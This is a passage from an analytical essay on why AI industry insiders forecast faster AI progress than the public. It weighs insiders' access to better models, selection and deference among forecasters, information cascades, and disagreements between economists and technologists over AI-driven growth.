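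Steady improvement can also feel like a jump to the person using the model. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step wrong 10% of the time will complete 12% of such jobs. If the error rate halves to 5%, it completes 36%. At 2.5% it completes 60%, and at 1.25% it completes 78%. Each improvement halves the error rate, but at some point the user stops doing the job by hand and gives it to the model. This may be what happened to many programmers with the models of November 2025, which Willison (2026) described as getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". People who only ask short questions would have noticed almost nothing, because a model with a 10% error rate already got a single step right nine times out of ten.

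METR's time horizon avoids the 128% problem. It used to double every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth in a year, but at the recent pace it grows between 8-fold and 16-fold a year. Anyone who learned the old rate and didn't check again would now greatly underestimate how fast the horizon is growing.

But people outside the labs can read the published graphs too. LEAP's superforecasters, for example, expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than LEAP's experts did. Knowing the trend is an advantage for anyone who pays attention, and that group only partly overlaps with the people who have access to the best models.

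Insiders who disagree about almost everything else seem to share this advantage. Pariser watched a session between Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will take a long time to absorb, and the lead writer of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They agreed that the length of coding tasks AI can do alone might quadruple within a year, but not that AI would soon be improving itself. Pariser came away thinking that Kapoor's side expects much faster change than people who don't follow AI closely, and that outsiders often mistake its position for a forecast of slow progress.

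Toner was more doubtful about extending curves. She observed that people in AI safety tend to make linear or exponential predictions, which another participant attributed to their training in mathematics and physics. An exponential trend in software tasks is good evidence about software tasks over the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about the labor market in 2035, which depends on many things the trend doesn't measure.

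### Right about direction

Williams calls himself a "responsible" sceptic, so his defense of the insiders is more interesting than one from a lab. The people he affectionately calls crazy believe that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress further. They expect this to lead quickly to systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and they expect those systems to transform the world soon after they arrive, instead of taking decades as electricity did.

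Each of these beliefs is about the direction of AI progress as well as its speed and scale, and Williams argues that the good objections only challenge the speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, that the resulting systems will be less powerful and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually. Even if those objections are right, AI could still contribute to its own development and surpass people at more and more tasks. Williams also says he knows of no decisive argument even about the speed, so sceptics have to accept that the enthusiasts may be completely right. He thinks public decisions should give that possibility a lot of weight.

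Williams supports the claim about direction with recent results. AI systems have found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also cites METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. That is direct evidence for the first of the three beliefs, at least in its weaker form.

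The American public also expects AI to improve, as its answers to LEAP and Anthropic show, so being right about the direction doesn't set insiders apart much. Williams's argument therefore works best against people who dismiss the technology altogether. It is less relevant to the gap between insiders and the public, who disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

The view does matter in practice, however. Suppose an insider expects a milestone in two years, but it takes six. That is a large forecasting error, but the milestone still arrives within most people's working lives and sooner than many governments could prepare for it. The error might make little difference to a student choosing a career.

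### Are the insiders' tasks typical?

Most jobs are less like programming than programmers tend to think. A senior official said at The Curve that AI wrote 90% of the code at one leading lab and that automated agents were already replacing some entry-level technical staff. Another participant told Pariser that this was misleading, because those jobs were rigid and well specified and the labs know better than anyone how to adapt a model to their own needs. If so, people who work at the labs would underestimate how hard it is to use AI as heavily elsewhere.

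Insiders can reply that the effects at Anthropic reach beyond engineering. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread. They also found that individual employees produced more after adopting new tools than before, so the most productive people adopting first can't explain the increase. But these results show what is possible under unusually good conditions, since Anthropic's salespeople sell a product with fast-growing demand and the company has rebuilt its work around AI.

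A better reply is that some forecasts don't depend on how well AI does typical tasks. Experience with AI in research is more relevant to predicting when AI will make a Nobel-level discovery than experience with AI in a restaurant. Insiders who think AI will speed up its own development are extrapolating from their own work, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments. Their experience is a much weaker basis for predicting what will happen to nurses or to the economy as a whole, and their advantage is smallest for the forecasts that most worry the public.

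Some critics think closeness to the technology does insiders' judgment more harm than good. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Williams thinks the record on AI capabilities supports the opposite conclusion. Insiders can know a lot about the models and still be biased about them, so evidence of bias would not show that they lack information.

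### Does distrust come from ignorance?

People who believe that insiders know more can easily come to believe that the public is worried because it knows less. Social scientists call this the deficit model, which holds that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it and will trust it once someone explains it. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* quotes Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, who says that a University College London survey found this assumption among AI researchers.

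Modhvadia disputes this view. She and a colleague at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British adults about particular uses of AI, and she concludes that people understand what AI might mean for society and hold nuanced views that don't depend on technical knowledge. Black and Asian respondents, for example, were much more concerned about facial recognition in policing. They have good reason to care about who gets stopped, even though they may know little about how the software works. The survey did find large gaps in awareness. While 61% of respondents had heard of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. But learning about its use in welfare decisions seems unlikely to make anyone less worried.

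American surveys also fit the deficit model badly. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Most people were positive about their own use and reported benefits such as learning new things. Yet 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Experts also share some of the public's distrust. In the Pew surveys, 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

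Misinformation does play a part in some places. Communications of the ACM also describes British focus groups on AI in defense, where researchers traced many assumptions to inaccurate stories and conspiracy theories on social media. Insiders can be ignorant too. In Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, a speaker who counted himself among the insiders thought they were "completely out of touch" with how the public feels about AI. He attributed this to thinking about the subject all day and living a different kind of life.

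These objections concern trust, though, and insiders could be right about the speed of progress even if the deficit model is wrong about trust. A nurse may understand what a hospital is likely to do with new software without knowing how quickly the software is improving. Explaining the trend to her might bring her timeline closer to an insider's and also make her more worried.

### What equal access should do

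If insiders expect faster progress because they have seen more, outsiders who get the same models and use them for similar work should come to expect faster progress too. The cleanest test would be to give a random half of a large group several months with the best AI agents, and ask everyone for the same forecasts before and after. Random assignment matters because enthusiasts seek out AI on their own. In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. Nearly two-thirds of these daily users described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, so they may have held their views before they started using AI.

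Surveys of existing users give this view mixed support. IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026) reports on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose expectations about how fast AI would improve were very similar across industries, regions and years of experience. This is consistent with the idea that people who use the same models come to expect the same progress. It fits Karpathy's account less well, because on that account programmers should expect faster progress than people in fields where AI has improved more slowly. But everyone in the survey had chosen to use Claude, so they may have had similar outlooks from the start.

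Heavy use of AI doesn't seem to fully explain the insiders' outlook. Most Anthropic staff, who use AI more than almost anyone, expect a steep rise in unemployment. But among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. People can worry about job loss without predicting it, and those whose jobs AI has already damaged may no longer use it at work. Still, if using AI were enough to produce the staff's expectations, daily users would presumably be at least as worried about jobs as non-users.

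An experiment could also separate the two advantages. One group might use an AI agent for work it does well, a second might use the same agent for ordinary office tasks, and a third might see only METR's graph with an explanation of how to read it. If Karpathy is right, the first group's forecasts should change much more than the second's. If the graph alone changed forecasts as much as months with the agent did, insiders' main advantage would be knowledge they could share with everyone else in an afternoon.

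## The view that insiders persuade one another

Critics, some of them in the AI safety community, think many insiders got their expectations from each other. On this view, people who already expected AGI soon went to work on AI, lost touch with anyone who doubted it, and repeated the opinions of a few admired forecasters until the repetition felt like evidence. If they are right, giving everyone the same AI models would do little to close the gap between insiders' expectations and the public's.

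### The complaint about insularity

In April 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with the AI safety community, posted *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Most of the post is about technology and economics, but the author also attacks the people who keep predicting AGI soon. To the author, they seem like a niche subculture "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other", going from ten years to five, three and then two, and getting more excited or anxious each time. The author also finds them intolerant of nonconformists and closed to even gentle criticism.

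Part of the technical argument is now out of date. It relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. Every AI model scored below 5% on it at the time, but by November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, had reported a score of almost 96%. The complaint about the community could still be correct, because people can be right about AI and still have bad habits of discussion.

Other critics share the community's worries about AI. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote timelines had worked them out themselves, and that the rest were deferring to people whose judgment they trusted. Clarke feared that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

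In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi reports often asking people who are confident that AGI is near to spell out their reasoning step by step, mostly without success. Tsvi's debate opponent, Abram, gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029, and admitted to being "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". Abram's median forecast put superintelligence decades away after conversations with Tsvi, but less than ten years away after conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of "AI 2027".

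Abram also had technical reasons. For example, OpenAI's o1 model was some evidence that labs could change their methods when the old ones stopped working well. People can be influenced by both evidence and the people around them without knowing how much each contributed.

The critics' complaints combine several processes that produce different evidence. Insiders might agree because of who joined the field, because they rely on the same sources, or because each person copies those who spoke earlier.

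### Who becomes an insider

Suppose 10,000 people have the skills to work on AI, and 1,000 of them expect AGI soon. If 40% of those 1,000 take jobs in AI, and so do 4% of the other 9,000, the field gains 400 people who expect AGI soon and 360 who don't. Because of this selection effect, about 53% of insiders expect AGI soon, compared with 10% of the original pool, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Selection also makes the outsiders slightly more skeptical, since only 6.5% of them expect AGI soon.

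The odds that an insider is a believer equal the odds in the original pool multiplied by the ratio of believers' joining rate to non-believers'. In this example, the original odds were 1 to 9 and believers were ten times as likely to join, so the odds among insiders are 10 to 9.

The same rule shows how much selection it would take to explain a real gap. Suppose the people who could have worked at Anthropic started with the public's beliefs, so that 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. For 91% of staff to expect it, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as doubters to end up at the company. That ratio seems high, but perhaps not impossible at a company whose leaders say that powerful AI is close. If technically trained people already expected more than the public did, weaker selection would be enough.

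A commenter replying to Clarke gave a real example from philosophy. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of those who specialize in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. If selection alone explained this difference, theists would have to be about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to choose the specialty. Most people would find that easy to believe, since theists have more reason to spend their careers on the subject. But some specialists may have become theists because they studied the arguments. The survey can't separate this effect from selection, and surveys of AI insiders have the same problem.

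Selecting people for a belief makes their agreement less informative, even if none of them copied the others. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that belief independently, but the selection guaranteed that they would agree. Likewise, an organizer who invites only people who "take AGI seriously" to a conference should not treat their agreement on that point as evidence for it.

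The arguments people hear are also selected. The commenter who raised the theism example asks whether the person giving you technical reasons to expect AGI soon would also tell you the counterarguments, and how you came to be talking to that person. A newcomer who hears six good arguments on one side and one on the other can reach the wrong conclusion even after judging each argument fairly.

But selection cannot explain why the same people change their minds. Between 2025 and 2026, for example, the same superforecasters in LEAP moved much closer to the experts' view of AI's impact, and nobody had recruited them for their interest in AI.

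### Many voices, few sources

Clarke worried that people would treat borrowed timelines as independent ones and become overconfident. Suppose a newcomer gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, then learns something that should double the odds, raising the chance to 18%. If ten friends report the same conclusion from the same source, and the newcomer counts each report as separate evidence, the odds double ten times and the chance rises to 99%.

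Nguyen borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein. Someone who reads a headline in one copy of a newspaper has some reason to believe it, but should not become more confident after checking a hundred more copies. Nor should someone become more confident in a guru's claim after hearing it from a hundred disciples who repeat whatever the guru says.

People who think for themselves can still share mistakes. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that the formula for correlated questions, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), also works for *n* equally accurate people, where *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. If *r* is 0.3, 100 people count as 100 / 30.7, or about three independent ones.

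| Group, if insiders' errors correlate at 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|
| 10 insiders | 2.70 |
| 100 insiders | 3.26 |
| 1,000 insiders | 3.33 |
| 100 insiders and one independent outsider | 4.26 |

However many insiders there are, they never count as more than 1/*r*, or 3.33, independent people. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds far more information than another 900 insiders. That information is mostly lost in a simple average of all 101 people, so the outsider needs much more weight than each insider.

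Nobody knows how correlated the errors in AGI forecasts are, because nobody can measure them yet. Gaba estimates in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.45. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) list higher figures from earlier research. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine predicted how many pages it would sell, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations among experts in sports forecasting reached 0.84 to 0.97. But the *Time* figure is for estimates rather than errors. Two perfectly accurate forecasters would always agree, so a high correlation between estimates doesn't necessarily mean that people are making the same mistakes.

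Experts can agree without ever having influenced each other. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available clues and adds some random error. If two experts who have never met use the same weights, and each one's random error has a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, their opinions will have a correlation of 1/1.25, or 0.8. Insiders who follow the same benchmarks, the same time-horizon graph and the same figures for spending on computing would agree for this reason alone.

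So insiders' agreement does not show that they persuaded one another. It should also reassure them less than they might think, because if the graph is a bad guide to the future, everyone who relied on it will be wrong.

Discussion can add to the correlation. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) describes an earlier finding that when people can see each other's predictions, their predictions become more alike and the group can become less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters now privately consult the same AI model, so they may share its mistakes even if they never discuss a question with each other. Insiders are probably more exposed to this than the public, since they use AI for much more of their work.

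### Whom people defer to

Clarke followed the warning with a survey in October 2022, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). In it, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their own judgment.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each named roughly twice as often as any remaining person, or more. Because some of these people relied on similar assumptions, Clarke counted Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra's main report as one cluster.

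This gives the "ten people" theory some support, but Clarke had expected less variety and fewer people who relied on their own judgment. The survey may understate deference. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often, and that people with their own views were more eager to respond because having one is "cool". A commenter suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. It is also unclear how closely someone must examine an argument before it counts as their own view.

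The sample was small and anyone could take part, so it may not represent even the users of the two sites. It also dates from the month before ChatGPT came out, and insiders may trust different people now. Abram, for instance, credits "AI 2027", which appeared in 2025, with strengthening a belief in short timelines.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. Many insiders today would consider that very slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later analysis that found she had underestimated how quickly the effective computing power behind AI would grow. That mistake led anyone who relied on her report to expect AI to arrive later.

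In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accuses Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement of having bad, "invalidly arrived-at" timelines that controlled funding. This sounds like the complaint in the 2025 forum post, except that Yudkowsky thinks the timelines were too long.

Copying can therefore lead insiders to expect either fast or slow progress, depending on what the few people they copy expect. Selection favors expectations of fast progress, because people who expect little from AI seldom choose to work on it. To explain why insiders expect *faster* progress than the public, critics need either selection or some reason why the people whom everyone copies are too optimistic about speed. Copying can only make the resulting error larger and insiders more confident in it.

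People who defer to insiders' public statements may also adopt an incomplete version of their views. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but did not want others to know.

### How sensible people can settle on the wrong answer

In an information cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

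Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also hears the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them.

The first person gives the answer her evidence suggests. The second person repeats that answer if his own evidence agrees with it. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

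Suppose the first two people have said yes, but the third person's evidence points to no. If the right answer is yes, the first person had a 70% chance of saying so. The second then had an 85% chance of agreeing, made up of the 70% chance that his evidence pointed to yes and half of the 30% chance that it pointed to no. The chance that both would say yes was therefore 59.5%. If the right answer is no, the same calculation gives 30% times 65%, or 19.5%. The two answers favor yes by about 3 to 1, while her own evidence favors no by only 7 to 3. Combined, they make yes 57% likely, so she says yes.

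The fourth person realizes that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he says yes too. So does everyone after him, even if most of them have evidence for no. If the first two people had disagreed, their answers would have canceled out and the third person would have relied on her own evidence.

| People who have answered | Group has settled on the right answer | Group has settled on the wrong answer | Still undecided |
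|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | less than 0.1% |

In the long run, the group settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, hardly better than one person's 70%. If 25 people had written down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. A thousand people may all say yes based only on the evidence of the first two.

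An admired forecaster can make matters worse by speaking first. If her evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, everyone who speaks after her should copy her, even if their own evidence points the other way. The group's forecast then reflects only her evidence. If her evidence were right 69% of the time instead, the second speaker would trust his own, and later speakers could learn from both of them.

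Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public fact can break a cascade, even if that fact is slightly less informative than one person's private evidence. Opinion among AI insiders does sometimes change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines "swept the AI world" after OpenAI's reasoning models in late 2024, went out of fashion in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026. AI kept improving gradually throughout this period.

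You would expect these swings if many people were copying each other, but people also had real news to react to, including the new reasoning models and the coding models of November 2025. Most of LEAP's experts and superforecasters hardly changed their long-range forecasts between 2025 and 2026. The mood of the conversation may be much less stable than the numerical forecasts people give when asked.

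The model also leaves out much of how people discuss AI, because its members answer only yes or no and never explain why. If people could see the evidence behind earlier answers, enough contrary evidence would eventually change the group's answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a result by Lee that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of options. AI forecasters usually give dates or probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or no, and some publish hundreds of pages of reasoning. A pure cascade is therefore unlikely among the people who write the main reports.

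Such persuasion is more likely among people who hear only that "everyone has short timelines" and must decide whether to change careers. A commenter on Clarke's post recalls asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people, who said they had also heard it from smart people, and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

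One remedy is to share reasons instead of conclusions. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi is reluctant to give probabilities, partly because they contribute to information cascades and hide the thinking behind them. Without a number, though, nobody can later check how accurate the forecaster was.

### Bubble or echo chamber?

Insiders who rarely hear from skeptics might be in an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a group that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and an echo chamber as one that actively discredits outsiders. To belong to an echo chamber, people must accept its core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders, so they learn to distrust the other side before hearing from it.

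Nguyen thinks that new evidence can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members expected hostile outsiders to make such claims.

AI insiders show signs of both a bubble and an echo chamber. One sign of a bubble is that the safety community, according to Geoffrey Miller's reply to Clarke, tends to ignore fields that might bear on timelines, such as cognitive science, evolutionary psychology and the history of technology. Miller also described "anti-deference", an echo-chamber effect in which a group treats a distrusted critic's opinion as evidence for the opposite. For example, if Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, says that they cannot produce AGI, people who don't take him seriously might expect AGI even sooner.

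A group can have some of these habits and still be open to criticism. The 2025 attack on insiders appeared on one of their own forums, where readers argued with it in detail, and Tsvi's objections led to a long public debate. At The Curve, a leading proponent of the "normal technology" view debated the lead writer on "AI 2027" in person. In a true echo chamber, members would not take such critics seriously. The 2025 author would probably answer that people can reply at length without considering what a critic says.

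Nobody can read every opinion about AI, so some filtering is unavoidable. Nguyen accepts that a good filter helps people find reliable information. Philosophers disagree about whether a bubble can ever be good for its members, and *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that anyone in one should try to get out. AI insiders might test themselves by trying to state the best case for slow progress well enough that a skeptic would accept it.

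### Borrowed opinions can be right

Most people learn most of what they know from others, and they are usually right to believe it. Nguyen cites work by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey on when agreement counts as evidence even if people did not reach it independently. Most scientists who accept climate change have never analyzed the data themselves, but their agreement is still some evidence for it because they are good at judging which specialists to trust.

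So it matters how insiders choose whom to trust. Clarke's examples of clear communication include someone who defers to Cotra because "she seems to have thought the most about it". That is a sensible reason, but a record of being right would be stronger evidence of accuracy. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes reading decades of old papers and posts before deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky, and finding his record worse than expected. Climate scientists have many tested predictions, but nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, so trust in AI forecasters has to rest on their shorter-range forecasts and the quality of their arguments.

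Outsiders copy one another too. Members of the public get many of their ideas about AI from the same news stories and from friends who read them. Economists learn similar models of growth, and superforecasters often use similar methods. If the public's errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten thousand members of the public also provide only about as much information as three independent people. The 2025 forum post itself reasonably defers to most AI experts, most superforecasters and the stock market. To show that copying explains the gap, critics would need evidence that insiders copy more than outsiders do, or that they copy less reliable people.

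A view can also be true even if people picked it up from one another. The dozen people who expected AI to pass a threshold in 2018 could not explain why, and their confidence seems to have come largely from Hassabis. Their listeners had much less evidence than it seemed, roughly one person's opinion rather than a dozen, but the prediction was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later.

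A group's combined judgment can be useful even when its members' errors are highly correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's. By this measure, a simple average never does worse than its members do on average, but it does only a little better when their errors are highly correlated. Someone who learns that insiders copy each other should therefore widen the range of dates they consider possible, but they would need another reason to move the middle of that range later.

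### Telling a cascade from shared evidence

Insiders who have seen the same strong evidence may give the same survey answers as insiders who have copied each other, but their reasons should differ. A commenter on Clarke's post argues that someone with a real model of AI progress could name several facts that, if different, would change their forecast. Someone who is only copying would mostly change their forecast when the people they trust changed theirs.

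The timing of changes in forecasts would also help distinguish shared evidence from copying. If people are responding to shared evidence, they should change their forecasts after new models and test results come out, and people who never speak to each other should do so at about the same time. If they are copying, their forecasts should follow the statements of influential people and spread through those people's contacts. Superforecasters' move towards the experts fits shared evidence better, because most superforecasters do not work in AI. But they can read the same popular forecasts as everyone else, so copying can't be ruled out.

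LEAP's experts disagree with each other too widely to be copying the same few people very closely. Anthropic's staff agree much more, at least about a Nobel-level discovery. The critics' explanations are most plausible for a group like this, whose members chose the same employer, talk to each other every day and rely on the same AI. But the staff also have unusually good access to new models, so either the critics' explanations or better information could explain their agreement.

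Another commenter on Clarke's post proposed measuring deference directly by asking people for a probability, telling them what someone else thinks, and asking again. Under one simple model, a person with no earlier evidence should multiply their own odds by the other person's, so someone who starts at 20% and hears 80% should end at 50%. Researchers could vary whether the second opinion came from an AI expert, a professor in another field or a member of the public, to see whose opinions people followed too closely.

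A lab could learn even more by following its recruits. It would ask them for forecasts before their first day and again a year later, and do the same with people who turned down a job offer. If recruits already expect much faster progress than other qualified people before they start, selection explains much of the gap. If their forecasts change only after they arrive, they must have learned something or been persuaded. To separate those two explanations, the lab could randomly assign some recruits to teams of skeptics and others to teams of enthusiasts, and give both groups access to the same models. If the two groups' forecasts still agreed after a year, their colleagues probably didn't cause the change.

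## The view that the groups start from different assumptions

Two people can know the same facts about AI and form their views independently, yet expect very different futures because they started with different beliefs about how the world changes. Someone who has studied how long electricity and computers took to have large effects will need much more evidence before treating AI as an exception than someone who thinks of AI as a huge new supply of workers and inventors. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) uses this idea to explain why years of argument about AI and economic growth have changed so few minds.

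### Economists and technologists

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. According to Asterisk, nearly all economists expect less than three percentage points, while AI insiders ("technologists" in the essay) expect much more, in some cases 30 points. An economy already growing by 2% a year would double every 14 years with three extra points of growth, and every two and a half years with 30.

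Some of these forecasts assume very different AI capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes one estimate that started from the tasks GPT-4 could do and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth a year. Another model, of an economy after AGI, produces productivity growth above 18%. Both could be right, since they assume different AI. Cunningham concluded that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists expect less growth mainly because they expect less capable AI.

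The two camps also overlap. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied* that more than 200 researchers and executives signed a statement in July 2026 declaring that AI could transform the economy significantly and rapidly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted sixteen Nobel laureates among them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that it would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. But people could sign the statement even if they thought rapid change was unlikely.

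### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divergence to bottlenecks, or "weak links". Suppose each unit of a product requires two kinds of work, and workers spend half their time on each. If AI does all of the first kind at no cost, the firm can move all its workers to the second kind and double its output. Making the AI better at the first kind would then add nothing, because that work is already free.

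If AI cuts the labor needed for a share *s* of the work to 1/*k* of what it was, output per worker rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of the work AI can help with | Output multiplies by, if that work needs a tenth of the labor | Output multiplies by, if it needs a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If AI is very capable, output depends almost entirely on how much of the last few percent of the work it can do. Two people who agree that AI will handle at least 90% of the work could still make estimates of output that differ by a factor of 100.

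The formula assumes that the product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. But people can often switch, for example by watching a recorded lecture instead of hiring a tutor. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily they can switch. In the standard model, if the elasticity is below one, the scarce kind of work limits output however abundant the other becomes. If it is one or higher, increasing one kind alone can raise output without limit.

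The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model in which AI takes over more and more tasks, including the invention of new ideas, and fitted it to data on past automation. Coey cites results in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100. But Asterisk notes that under other assumptions, growth in the same model passes 20% and heads towards infinity. A reader who already expects strong bottlenecks will find the assumptions behind the slower growth realistic, while a technologist will prefer those behind the faster growth.

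Growth also depends on how quickly people adopt a technology. If AI doubles output over ten years, it will add about seven percentage points to annual growth, but if the doubling takes thirty years, it will add only a little over two. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, a conversation with Krugman, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson recalled that *Time* named the computer its machine of the year around 1982. Computers completely changed Krugman's own work, since he no longer had to visit a computer center at three in the morning to run his statistics. But productivity growth barely moved until the 1990s, when it more than doubled to about 3% a year.

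Slow adoption is central to the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent an AI method, companies build products with it, individuals start using those products, and organizations and legal systems adapt to them. Faster progress at the first stage does little to speed up the last, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Product development can also be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving car companies, for instance, had to gain experience on real roads gradually because an error could kill someone.

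Demand may also limit growth. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) argues that almost all economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. For comparison, broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

### AI that does research

Technologists reply that AI will also work on removing the bottlenecks. In today's economy, new ideas raise output, but higher output doesn't create many more researchers, because richer people don't have more children. If AI can do research, a company can turn income into researchers by buying more computers.

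Suppose AI and robots do all the work, and each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. If the owners reinvest 30% of the output, they add 15 cents of new machines per dollar, and if 5 cents' worth wears out, the economy grows by 10% a year. When AI researchers find ways for the same machines to produce 75 cents, the owners add 22.5 cents and growth rises to 17.5%. Each further discovery raises the growth rate again, but in an economy that needs human workers, the extra machines would soon have nobody to run them.

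But research has weak links too. A drug trial has to follow patients for months, and a chip factory takes years to build. By the formula above, if AI can do only 90% of research work, it can speed research up at most tenfold. Technologists can answer that better AI would need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, but nobody knows how much that would help.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that many objections to explosive growth lack numbers. For example, pointing out that physical limits exist does not show that they would stop growth at 3% instead of 30%. The review treats regulation as a more serious objection, but argues that governments would have to coordinate worldwide for a long time while AI became cheaper to train and more tempting to use. According to Karger and colleagues, even Erdil and Besiroglu, two of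 the idea's leading defenders, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can replace human labor broadly.

Besiroglu also debated the skeptic Matt Clancy in Asterisk in 2023. Clancy writes in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that Besiroglu thought growth of 20% a year or more was pretty likely if AI could do every kind of human mental work, while Clancy thought it was pretty unlikely even with sufficiently advanced AI. They therefore disagreed about how AI would affect the economy, not about when it would arrive.

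### The same AI, different growth

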